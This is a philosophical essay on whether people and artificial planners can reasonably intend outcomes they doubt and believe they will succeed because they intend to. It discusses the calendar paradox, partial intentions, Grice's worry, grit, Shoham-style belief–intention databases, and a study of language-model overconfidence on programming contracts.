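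The swimmer has reason to try once her chance of success reaches 2%, and reason to prepare for failure until it reaches 98%, so no single threshold works for both decisions. Both thresholds also depend on the stakes. If she lost 10 units by swimming, she would need a 10% chance of success to justify it. If she lost 30 by calling the lifeboat, she could reasonably skip the call once her chance of success passed 50%.

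### Ten likely errands and an unlikely month

Thresholds cause another problem for people with several intentions. Suppose a woman has ten errands to do this month. They are independent of one another, and each has a 90% chance of success. The chance that she will do all ten is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If intending requires a credence above 0.5, she can intend each errand but can't intend to do all ten. The same problem arises with only seven errands, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. To have a 90% chance of finishing all ten, she would need about a 99% chance of success on each.

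The philosopher Sam Shpall calls a puzzle of this kind the calendar paradox. Goldstein (2016), in *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, traces it to a conflict between two norms. The first is the consistency norm, which Mara breaks. Under the second, if a person may intend one thing and may intend another, she may intend to do both.

The woman may intend each errand, so by repeated use of the second norm she may intend to do all ten. But she thinks it 65% likely that she won't do them all, and if that is enough for her to believe she won't, the consistency norm forbids her to intend it. With thirty errands, her chance of doing them all falls to 4%, and it becomes hard to deny that she believes she will fail at something.

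The puzzle resembles an older one about belief, the preface paradox. A historian has good evidence for every claim in her book, but admits in the preface that at least one of them is probably false. Many philosophers conclude that she needn't believe the conjunction of everything she believes. The woman with the errands could likewise reject the second norm. She would then comply with the norm that Mara breaks, because she doesn't expect to fail at any single errand. Bratman's broader demand, that a person be able to carry out all her intentions while all her beliefs are true, is harder to defend, because nearly everyone with a long to-do list would violate it.

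The possible-worlds logics avoid this result by treating belief as certainty. The woman finishes the whole list in at least one world compatible with her beliefs, so she can intend to finish it. Goldstein's case of Susan is harder for them. Susan wants to visit 20 cathedrals in Europe and works out how and when to get to each, but she can afford only 19 tickets. Strikes and special events often upset such plans, so she is confident that she will miss at least one cathedral. She plans all 20 visits, and also plans to skip at least one. She doesn't visit all 20 in any world compatible with her beliefs, so the realism constraints exclude her intentions, as they exclude an intention to hit both of Bratman's linked targets.

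Bratman could say that Susan intends only to try to visit each cathedral. Goldstein finds this less plausible for 20 actions than for two. But Susan's case is a weaker counterexample because her plan has a flaw. If each visit has a 90% chance of going ahead, there is about a 12% chance that none falls through, and she then reaches the last cathedral without enough money for a ticket. She would do better to intend the first 19 visits and to make the last conditional on having missed one. Those intentions are consistent with her beliefs. This solution isn't open to the woman with ten errands, because she has the time and money for all of them.

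### Partial intentions

Another response is to deny that intentions are all or nothing. Richard Holton argues in *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008) that a person can partly intend something, as she can partly believe it. According to Ginet's review of Holton's later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton defines an intention as partial if it is designed to achieve some end and the person has at least one alternative intention designed to achieve the same end.

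One of Holton's examples is a man with a fallen tree across his driveway. He plans to lever it off with a crowbar. If that fails, he will cut it up with a chainsaw, then try dragging it with his car, and finally pay for an expensive removal service. Holton says the man partially intends each of these. He can't do all of them, but partial intentions, like partial beliefs, don't have to be consistent with one another the way full ones do.

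This fits the swimmer once she has called the lifeboat. She partially intends to save the man by swimming and partially by calling, so she can pursue both without planning on either. On an empty coast, though, she has no alternative, so by Holton's definition her intention is full even though her chance of success is 5%. A person with two almost certain ways of reaching an end would have two partial intentions. Whether an intention is partial therefore depends on having a backup plan, and someone can have serious doubts without one. As Goldstein points out, the definition doesn't solve the calendar paradox either, since the actions in that puzzle need not serve a common end.

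Ginet doubts that partial intentions are needed. He thinks the man with the tree has one full intention with several conditions: to use the crowbar, to use the chainsaw if the crowbar fails, and so on. The parts of this plan are consistent with each other.

Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, tests this kind of answer on another of Holton's examples. A man has to return some overdue library books today or renew them online. He may forget to stop at the library on his way home, so he packs both the books and his laptop. Archer objects that "if I don't return them, I will renew them" is logically equivalent to "I will return them or renew them". He argues that the man's intention to return the books already satisfies this, so a conditional intention can't explain why it would be irrational to leave the laptop behind. Ginet's description survives this objection, because the intention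 to return the books satisfies the disjunction only if the man carries it out, and he packs the laptop in case he forgets.

Archer thinks the man intends to avoid losing his borrowing rights and intends to *try* each method. Holton had rejected this view because the man faces no obstacle and may forget even to try, the same reasons it is awkward for the forgetful cyclist. Archer answers that forgetfulness is an obstacle too, and that people can intend to try something and then not try it. His more basic objection is that Holton can't define a partial intention as having two competing plans, because that is the situation partial intentions are supposed to explain.

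Goldstein defines intention in a way that allows degrees. Someone with a full intention is disposed to do the action, to look for means to it and not to reconsider it. The strength of each disposition is the proportion of relevant cases in which she would behave that way, and the degree of her intention is a weighted average of the three strengths. Goldstein argues that these degrees should obey the laws of probability. The woman with the errands can then intend each errand strongly and the whole list only weakly.

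This average has a difficulty with long shots. Suppose that in every relevant case the swimmer would look for ways to reach the man and wouldn't reconsider, but that she would save him in only 5% of them. If the three dispositions have equal weight, she intends to save him to degree (0.05 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.68. That figure combines her determination with her chance of success. She needs to keep them apart, because her low chance is a reason to call the lifeboat even while her determination keeps her swimming. Goldstein leaves the weights open and says there may be other dispositions to include, but adding more would not separate the two.

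### Weighing goals by degree

Designers of artificial agents have instead treated beliefs and desires as matters of degree. *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation* (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2010) uses possibility theory, in which an agent rates how possible each world is from 0 to 1. At least one world must get a 1. A claim is as possible as the most possible world in which it is true, and the agent's degree of belief in it is 1 minus the possibility that it is false.

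Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1. If the swimmer gives success a possibility of 0.2 and failure a possibility of 1, she believes to degree 0.8 that she will fail and to degree 0 that she will succeed. The model still treats the rescue as compatible with her beliefs, because its possibility is above zero. It excludes only desires she is completely certain she can't fulfil.

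The rescue is compatible with her beliefs, but that does not make it her goal. The agent first finds the highest level of possibility at which it can fulfil any of its desires, then chooses the most desirable set of desires at that level. Suppose the swimmer also has a faint wish to keep her clothes dry. She can certainly do that by staying on the beach, so dry clothes have a possibility of 1 and become her goal, however much more she wants to save the man. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi describe their agents as "pragmatic and risk-averse", which seems too favourable a description of an agent that makes this choice.

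A designer could instead require a minimum possibility of 0.2 and have the agent choose the most desirable set of desires that meets it. The swimmer would then go in. But with a fixed minimum, the agent still can't weigh how much better one outcome is against how much less possible it is.

Rao and Georgeff make that comparison possible by adding probabilities and payoffs to their branching worlds. In their example, a politician named Phil values winning a Senate seat at 300, keeping his safe House seat at 200, and running for the Senate and losing at 100. If we ignore the poll he could commission, running for the Senate is the better choice only when his chance of winning is above 50%. A large enough payoff can justify an attempt that will probably fail. If winning were worth 2,100, for example, a chance above 5% would be enough.

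Using the same method, the swimmer would compare whole courses of action, including the one in which she calls the lifeboat and then swims. She could then intend both actions without intending the rescue, just as Phil can intend to run without intending to win. But she has to think of the lifeboat first. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that real agents often can't list all their alternatives, and they rely on existing intentions to narrow the choice.

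Tests of language models help separate overconfident forecasts from choices made against a forecast. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. For each contract, a model forecast its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The models could complete half of the contracts on average, but all of them forecast a higher rate, even after repeated failures. Their decisions were approximately rational given their forecasts, since each model fairly consistently accepted contracts above some level of confidence and declined those below it. Their losses came mainly from bad forecasts. A model that accepted a contract after forecasting a 5% chance of success would be making a different mistake, since its own forecast would imply an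 average loss of 90 cents. The experiment may have made such conflicts less likely, because the models gave the forecast and the decision in a single reply and were told to decline work they were not confident about. The results describe systems from late 2025, the newest being GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The value of succeeding, trying and intending

The swimmer has a reason to try because success would be valuable, but an attempt can also be valuable in itself. If knowing that someone had tried would comfort the man's family, and this comfort is worth 3 units, the swim is worth 1 even if she has no chance of saving him. Ludwig's driver has this kind of reason to turn the key of a car with a dead battery, since the attempt may calm his neighbour.

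Kavka's toxin puzzle separates the value of having an intention from the value of acting on it. The billionaire pays you for intending at midnight to drink the toxin the next day, whether or not you drink it. Suppose the million dollars is worth 1,000 units to you and the day of illness is worth −10.

| At midnight | You drink the toxin | You don't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| You intend to drink | 990 | 1,000 |
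| You don't intend to drink | −10 | 0 |

The best result is to intend to drink and then not do it. Whatever happens at midnight, you will be 10 units better off the next day if you don't drink the toxin. You can foresee this, which on Mele's view keeps you from forming the intention. The table is misleading because it presents the intention and the drinking as two separate choices. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action and concluded that the resulting action was irrational.

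People can sometimes earn a reward for an intention, however. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, discusses an offer imagined by Howard Sobel: you get a nickel now if you now intend to hand over a red pencil in five minutes, and you keep the nickel whether or not you hand it over. Mintoff thinks a rational person could form this intention. Handing over a pencil is hardly any trouble, so you can easily expect to do it. This suggests that the obstacle in Kavka's puzzle is that you expect to refuse to drink, not simply that the reward is for an intention.

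Mintoff still asks what reason anyone would have to hand over the pencil once the nickel is secured. Sobel suggests that a firm decision can make the alternatives impossible, just as handcuffing herself to the stove would keep a person from answering the door. Mintoff replies that someone in handcuffs can't reconsider and may be struggling to get free, so her state is not an intention. Bratman mentions, without endorsing it, another possible reason, which is that people want to stick to their decisions. That desire could easily outweigh the bother of handing over a pencil, but it would have to be unusually strong to outweigh a day of illness.

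Ginet also argues that someone who resolves to resist a temptation thinks giving in later would be a mistake, whereas someone who tries to resolve to drink the toxin knows that changing his mind later would be correct. The swimmer may expect to want to turn back when she is cold and tired. She can sensibly resolve to keep going if she thinks turning back would be a mistake, but her resolution should not cover the case where she sees the lifeboat reach the man first.

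A reward for intending an outcome is not a reason to plan on that outcome. If someone paid Mara 50 units for intending at noon to be on the evening ferry, the ferry would be no more likely to sail, and she would still need her hotel room. Perhaps she couldn't sincerely intend to cross without giving up the room. If a night without a bed is as bad for her as losing 20 units, she would come out 30 ahead, but she would have to accept that loss to form the intention, and her plan for the evening would be as bad as before.

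## Believing in success because one intends it

If Mara came to believe that she would be on the ferry, her intention would no longer conflict with her beliefs. This would satisfy the consistency norm, but the norm gives her no grounds for the new belief. She has no other grounds while the operator's notice stands, so the belief would be wishful, as her intention had been.

Yet people often believe they will do something because they have decided to, and nobody objects. At noon Mara has no idea where she will be at six. She then decides to walk to the harbour, believes she will be there at six, and asks a colleague to meet her at the gate. She has received no news and has only made up her mind. Her belief seems reasonable, but it is not obvious why.

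### Grice's worry

H. P. Grice raised this problem in his lecture *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971). It is most pressing for cognitivists about intention. Russell, in *Acting as a Reason*, sets out an argument of this kind, which runs as follows in Mara's case:

1. Before she decides, Mara lacks sufficient evidence that she will walk to the harbour.
2. She decides to go because she wants to go more than she wants to do anything else.
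3. If intending involves believing, then in deciding to go she comes to believe that she will go.
4. She therefore comes to believe it without sufficient evidence, because she wants it to be true.
5. It is normally irrational to form a belief in that way.
6. But it is perfectly rational to decide to go for a walk.

Cognitivists seem to allow what Grice called "licensed wishful thinking". Deciding would make it permissible for Mara to form a belief that she would otherwise be wrong to form.

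Rejecting step 3 removes the contradiction but leaves part of the problem. Mara still believes she will be at the harbour, whether or not that belief is part of her intention, and she has told her colleague to rely on it. Grice himself proposed that a person who intends to do something wills it and believes that her willing it will bring it about. She can have ordinary evidence for that belief, such as her experience of what happens when she sets her mind to things.

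### Beliefs that make themselves true

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), David Velleman accepts that intentions are beliefs and that people form them ahead of the evidence. He thinks these beliefs are acceptable because they tend to make themselves true. People want to understand what they are doing, so they have a motive to do what they expect to do. If Mara believes she will walk to the harbour, that belief helps to get her there, whereas a gambler's belief that his horse will win does not affect the race.

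Suppose Mara goes to the harbour on 98% of the evenings when she believes she will, and on 2% of the evenings when she believes she won't. Once she forms either belief, she will have good evidence for it. The evidence available beforehand doesn't favour either one, so she can choose the belief that matches what she wants to do, with little risk of being wrong.

Rae Langton objects that this makes every intention a leap of faith, because the belief is not yet justified when Mara forms it, and the expectation that it will be justified a moment later does not help. Russell agrees, and says that Velleman has replaced one form of irrationality with another.

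Langton's objection seems too strict when the person has good evidence of what her belief would cause. Mara knows that if she comes to believe she will walk to the harbour, she almost certainly will walk there. The usual demand for evidence protects people from false beliefs, and hers is unlikely to be false. If she formed the belief without knowing whether it would affect what she does, the objection would be much more persuasive, even if the belief happened to come true.

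How a belief comes true also matters. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, repeats Alfred Mele's example of a philosopher who intends to knock over his glass of water to distract his commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass to the floor. If his intention was a belief that he would knock over the glass, it caused something very close to what he believed would happen, but only by accident. He had no reason to expect that his nerves would make him do it. Velleman therefore needs the person to have some grounds to think that her belief will lead to action in the normal way.

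None of this helps Mara with the cancelled ferry, because her belief can get her to the quay but can't make the operator run the ferry.

### Knowing how to do it

Kieran Setiya bases the permission to believe on the person's abilities. Holmen (2011) explains in *Ethics and the Nature of Action* that Setiya thinks an intention is a belief that also motivates, as a desire does. Its content is that one is "hereby" doing something for a certain reason. Such a belief can be reasonable without prior evidence if the person knows how to do the thing. Someone who knows how to bake bread can decide to bake some and believe that she will, while someone who doesn't should intend only to try, or to learn. Since know-how is a kind of knowledge, Setiya can say the permission comes from what the person knows and not from what she wants.

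Paul criticised this account in *Intention, Belief, and Wishful Thinking* (2009). Russell, who draws on Paul's paper, gives two objections, one of which is that people can rationally intend things they do not yet know how to do. For example, a man who cannot yet dance the tango may intend to dance it at his wedding, and take lessons because of that intention.

The other objection brings back Grice's worry. Suppose Mara knows how to get to the harbour and how to get to the theatre, but can't do both this evening. Her know-how supports the belief that she will be at the harbour and the belief that she will be at the theatre equally. If she comes to believe that she will be at the harbour, she does so because she would rather go there, so her desire still determines what she believes.

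Setiya could reply that know-how permits either belief and that Mara's desire only determines which one she forms. But when the evidence is equally good on both sides, desire normally shouldn't decide what someone believes. A juror with equally good evidence against two suspects shouldn't convict one because he dislikes him. Mara's case differs because her belief will help determine where she goes, while the juror's belief has no effect on who committed the crime. To explain this difference, Setiya seems to need Velleman's idea that the belief makes itself true.

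Knowing how to do something is also not enough on its own to justify believing that one will succeed. Mara knows how to board a ferry, but that gives her no reason to expect a ferry to come tonight.

### Inferring success from a decision

Paul's own explanation, in *How We Know What We're Doing* (2009), treats the belief as a conclusion from evidence. On her view, an intention is not a belief, and Mara reaches her belief about the evening in a few easy steps:

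1. She decides to walk to the harbour and so forms an intention.
2. She knows that she has this intention.
3. She also knows that she usually carries out such intentions, that she is fit enough for the walk and that the road is open.
4. She infers that she will be at the harbour.

Her desire explains her intention, but she believes she will succeed because of her evidence, so Grice's worry no longer arises. Her position is still special, because she knows about her decision before anyone else does. Russell contrasts this with someone who sits on his phone and discovers from the ringing that he is calling a friend, which anyone beside him could have discovered in the same way.

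Paul's account also gives sensible results in the harder cases. The forgetful cyclist can't infer that he will stop at the bookstore, because he knows he tends to ride home on automatic pilot. Mara can't infer that she will be aboard the ferry, however firmly she intends to be, because she knows the operator has cancelled it.

Russell thinks Paul's account gives up too much. He follows Anscombe in holding that a person acts intentionally only if she knows what she is doing, that this knowledge does not rest on evidence, and that it brings the action about. Paul has to reject all three claims. Russell sees an intention as an early stage of the action itself, as a tadpole is an early stage of a frog, and the knowledge involved as knowledge of how to act. If he is right, Mara's intention doesn't contain a forecast that needs defending. But she would still need grounds for the forecast she gave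 her colleague, and Paul's inference would be an obvious way to supply them.

*Alienation or Regress* (2020) raises another difficulty for inferential accounts, arguing that they leave people either knowing their own actions in an alienated way or depending on inferences that lead to a vicious regress. This is a serious objection to a theory of how people know what they are doing now, but it has less force against a forecast about this evening, because it seems quite natural for Mara to consider how such evenings have gone before.

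### How often people do what they intend

The inference depends on people carrying out their intentions. Sheeran and Webb (2016) review the evidence in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* and conclude that people do so about half the time. Much of this research concerns things that people find hard to do or to keep up, such as exercising, eating well and taking medication, so the figure shouldn't be applied to something as easy as a short walk. But someone who reasons "I intend to exercise every day, so I will" is relying on a very weak premise.

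People's intentions still help predict their later behaviour. Across 422 studies, the average correlation between the two was 0.53, which is large by the standards of psychology. But part of that correlation could arise because people tend to intend what they would have done anyway. Experiments that change people's intentions are a better test of their effect. In these, a medium-to-large change in intentions changed behaviour by only 0.36 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person with strengthened intentions did better than about 64% of the comparison group.

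Many intentions fail for ordinary reasons. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do what they intended after only five seconds. When the researchers divided the participants' attention, 24% forgot. People also miss opportunities, give in to temptation and put things off.

People who think an action is easy, or feel in control of it, are not consistently more likely to carry out their intentions. Sheeran and Webb suggest this may be because people generally underestimate how difficult things will be. An intention that has stayed the same over time is a better sign that someone will succeed than confidence is.

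How people plan also affects whether they succeed. An if-then plan links an opportunity or obstacle to a response, as in "If I pass the pharmacy, I will collect my prescription". In a review of 94 studies, people who made such plans did better by 0.65 standard deviations than people who only formed intentions. Assuming a bell curve again, the average planner did better than about 74% of those who only formed intentions. Someone who has made an if-then plan therefore has better grounds for expecting success than someone who has only decided to act.

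### Resolving against a bad record

Now suppose the ferry is running, but Mara might miss it by stopping at the harbour pub. On eight of the last ten Fridays, she intended to catch the ferry but stopped for a drink and stayed until it had gone. This Friday she resolves to walk past the pub. If she judges her chances of catching the ferry by that record, she should put them at about 20% and expect to fail.

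Berislav Marušić argues in *Evidence and Agency* (2015) that when something is up to a person, she should settle whether she will do it by considering her reasons and deciding. Whether Mara walks past the pub is up to her. If she consulted her record instead, she would be treating her own conduct as something that happens to her, like the weather. So on his view, if she has good reasons to catch the ferry and sincerely resolves to do so, she may believe that she will, even though her evidence suggests that she may well not. This does not entitle her to believe that a cancelled ferry will sail, because that is up to the operator.

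This is partly right. If a friend asked Mara whether she was coming and she replied that, statistically, she probably wasn't, he could fairly tell her to make up her mind, because she still has to choose, whatever her record.

But suppose she made an equally sincere resolution, for equally good reasons, on each of the ten Fridays. On Marušić's view, she was entitled each time to believe that she would catch the ferry, and she was wrong eight times. It is hard to see how such an unreliable way of forming beliefs could be reasonable. Marušić could answer that she couldn't sincerely resolve to catch the ferry without believing that she would. That follows if intending involves believing, but Bratman and Paul would say that she can resolve to go while leaving open whether she will manage it.

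It is also unclear how much is up to Mara when she makes her resolution at home in the afternoon. That resolution only influences the choice that matters, which she makes later at the pub door, when she is cold and can hear her friends inside.

The belief could even make her less likely to succeed. Suppose a coastal path to the quay avoids the pub but takes ten minutes longer. If Mara takes it as settled that she will walk past the pub without going in, she has no reason to take the longer route. If she takes her record seriously, she will choose the path, or at least make an if-then plan to cross the road when she sees the pub sign. Either precaution would also give her a reason to expect a better result than last Friday's, because she took neither on the ten Fridays in her record, so that evidence would no longer apply in the same way.

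Her friend on the island can't answer the question by deciding, because the choice isn't his. If all he knows is that she has resolved again, he should probably wait for her call before driving to the pier.

### Grit and discouraging evidence

Many long-term goals depend partly on effort and partly on other people or on luck. In *Grit* (2019), Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul ask whether it can be rational to stay confident about such goals after repeated setbacks. They point out that rejections, injuries and failures are evidence that one will not succeed. They also observe that people often give up because they lose confidence, so someone who keeps her confidence is more likely to persevere.

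Unlike Marušić, they take the evidence into account, but they argue that it rarely dictates exactly when a person must change her mind. Within limits, she can have a policy of waiting for more discouraging evidence than a less persistent person would before concluding that further effort is pointless.

An invented example shows how much reasonable levels of confidence can differ. A novelist sends her book to agents. She starts out thinking the book is as likely to be promising as not. She thinks an agent would accept an unpromising book 1% of the time, but is unsure how often agents accept promising ones. After each rejection, she multiplies the odds that her book is promising by the probability that an agent rejects a promising book, divided by the probability that an agent rejects an unpromising one. The table shows how confident she should be under two assumptions about how often agents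 accept promising books.

| Rejections | If agents accept 10% of promising books | If agents accept 5% of promising books |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 13% | 30% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 1.6% |

If she has no good reason to prefer either assumption, she may reasonably be less discouraged by 20 rejections than another writer would be. After 100 rejections, she should have very little confidence on either assumption.

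Morton and Paul conclude that grit can be rational, although it often isn't, and that this depends partly on a person's usual circumstances. If good work in her field normally gets many rejections, it makes sense to have a policy of not losing heart quickly.

A critic may still suspect that this is wishful belief, since the novelist wants her book to succeed and has adopted a standard that lets her go on expecting it to. The suspicion is fair if she chose the standard after counting the rejections, or if she needs twenty refusals to become doubtful but only one friendly letter to become sure. It is weaker if she would apply the same standard to a stranger's book. Even then, a person who is slow to accept bad news will recognise a hopeless project later than she could have. Sheeran and Webb note that people find it hard to abandon futile goals, and that intending to stop is often not enough.

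### Shoham's optimistic planner

Planning programs also need to reason from their own intentions, because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed a way of doing this in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009). He imagines a planner that keeps its beliefs in one database and its intended actions in another. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can perform it, and postconditions, which are its results. In *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions*, van Zee, Dastani and colleagues (2015) list the conditions that Shoham places on the two databases:

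- The beliefs are consistent with one another.
- The planner intends at most one action at any time.
- If it intends an action, it believes that the postconditions will hold.
- If it intends an action, it does not believe that the preconditions fail to hold.

Suppose the action is boarding the ferry. Its precondition is that the ferry is running, and its postcondition is that the traveller is aboard. A traveller who has heard nothing about tonight's service can adopt the action, because she doesn't believe the ferry isn't running. She must then believe she will be aboard, and she can arrange a lift from the pier. Mara can't adopt the action, because she believes its precondition is false.

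Shoham therefore lets an agent intend an action without believing that its preconditions hold, but requires the agent to believe that it will have its intended effects. He calls this an "optimistic stance" and thinks it suits planners, which often don't establish all the preconditions until they have finished planning, and sometimes not even then. But the forgetful cyclist would still have to believe that he will reach the bookstore if he intends to stop there.

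The optimism is risky because the traveller could infer from being aboard that the ferry runs, just as the customer in Thomason's café inferred from wanting decaf that the café had some. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) describe a researcher who intends to present a paper at next year's conference. They say that if he concluded that he would finish the paper in time and that the organisers would accept it, his belief would rest on "irrational wishful thinking".

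### Keeping two sets of beliefs

Their solution is to separate beliefs that depend on intentions from beliefs that don't. An agent's strong beliefs concern what is possible or inevitable however it acts. Its weak beliefs are what follows when it adds the assumption that it will perform its intended actions. ("Strong" and "weak" have nothing to do with confidence here.) If SB is the set of strong beliefs and I the set of intended actions with their times, the weak beliefs are:

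WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I})

Here do(a)ₜ means that the agent performs action a at time t, and Cn stands for everything that follows logically. The traveller who has heard nothing about the ferry reasons like this:

1. She intends to board at eight, so she adds the assumption that she boards at eight.
2. By one axiom, performing an action brings about its postconditions. She weakly believes that she will then be aboard.
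3. Whatever she does must be possible, so she weakly believes that she can board at eight.
4. By another axiom, if an action's preconditions hold, the action is possible. The axiom does not work in the other direction, so she can't conclude from step 3 that the ferry is running.

Van Zee and colleagues mention a stronger version of the axiom in step 4, under which an action is possible exactly when its preconditions hold. Under that version, the traveller's intention to board the ferry would be enough for her to conclude that it was running.

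The one-way axiom doesn't block every such conclusion. The traveller may also strongly believe that nobody can be aboard a ferry that isn't running. Combined with her weak belief that she will be aboard, this again implies that the ferry is running. The more important safeguard is the feasibility test, under which her intentions are coherent if her *strong* beliefs don't rule out her carrying them all out. Anything she concludes from her intention is only a weak belief, so it can't help the intention pass. If she later reads that the ferry is off, she adds this to her strong beliefs, the intention fails the test, and she has to drop it.

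When an agent drops an intention, it also drops the beliefs that depended on it. Van Zee and Doder, in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions*, describe an agent in Luxembourg that intends to attend a conference in New York and then visit a colleague there. If it learns that its flight is cancelled, it drops the conference, then the belief that it will be in New York, and then the visit. Adopting or dropping an intention never changes the agent's strong beliefs. This also keeps the agent from repeating Dudley's mistake, because the belief that a plan will succeed can't enter the database that shows why the plan is needed.

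The feasibility test has to examine the plan as a whole. An earlier version, by Icard, Pacuit and Shoham, required only a possible course of events in which the preconditions of every intended action held. Suppose the agent can afford the New York conference in July or another in The Hague in August, but not both. If it stays at home in July, it has enough money for New York that month and still has enough for The Hague in August. A plan to attend both therefore passed the earlier test. Van Zee and Doder fix this by giving preconditions to whole sequences of actions, so the agent has to be able to afford the second trip after paying for the first.

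A plan can pass the improved test and still lead to strange beliefs. Van Zee and colleagues imagine Bobby, a household robot that intends to buy food and later to buy cleaning equipment, but has money for only one of them. Its intentions are coherent if it could rob a bank in between. If there is no other way to carry out both, the database may imply that Bobby will rob the bank, even though it would rather not. A sensible person would take this as a reason to give up one of the purchases.

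The test also allows very risky plans, since it requires only that success be possible. Van Zee and colleagues suggest replacing it with a minimum probability that the agent can carry out its plan, lower than the probability required for belief. Suppose the minimum is 30% and the traveller thinks there is a 40% chance that the ferry is running. The revised test allows her to intend to board. If she does, she weakly believes that she will be aboard, because her weak beliefs are based on the assumption that she boards. If she gave up her hotel room because of that belief, she would make the same mistake as a swimmer who doesn't call the lifeboat because she is planning on a rescue. She can use her weak beliefs to decide what to do once she is on the island, but she has to use the 40% chance to decide whether to keep the room.

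### Matching the belief to the effect

A person who expects to succeed because she intends to can test her belief by asking whether her intention makes success more likely, and whether she believes more than that effect supports.

She answers the first question by comparing her chance of success with and without the intention. She answers the second by comparing her confidence with her chance of success once she intends the outcome. The figures below are for Mara, and the 20% comes from the two Fridays on which she caught the ferry.

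| What Mara intends | Chance without the intention | Chance with it | What her intention supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| To walk to the harbour | 2% | 98% | Believing that she will |
| To pass the pub and catch the ferry, with no precautions | 0% | 20% | Some hope, but not a belief that she will |
| To be on a ferry that the operator has cancelled | 0% | 0% | Nothing |

The cancelled ferry fails the first question, as do attempts whose odds don't depend on what the person believes. The wishful thinker in Lorini's logic also fails it, because a strong desire is enough to produce the belief, whether or not the desire affects the outcome. Mara's resolution about the pub passes the first question. Marušić would let her believe that she will catch the ferry, but given her record so far, that belief fails the second question.

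Confidence can also affect the outcome in its own right. William James imagined a mountaineer who can escape only by a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to clear the gap if she trusts herself. Suppose her chance of clearing it is 0.3 + 0.6*c*, where *c* is her confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If she is 50% confident, her chance is 60%, so she has reason to be more confident than she is. Her confidence matches her chance when:

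*c* = 0.3 + 0.6*c*, so *c* = 0.75

If she is no more than 75% confident of making the leap, her confidence helps make her chance of success at least as high as she believes it is. Complete confidence would raise her chance further, to 90%, but she would then be certain of success despite a 10% chance of failure. If the leap is her only way out, the better chance may justify that mistake.

She also needs to know that confidence helps, and the research that Sheeran and Webb review is mixed. People put more effort into optimistic goals than into realistic ones and perform better as a result, but people who are making good progress and expect to succeed may stop trying too early. If the mountaineer could instead walk for an hour to a bridge, she should decide whether to do so before she works up her courage, or she will dismiss it as the overconfident swimmer dismissed the lifeboat.
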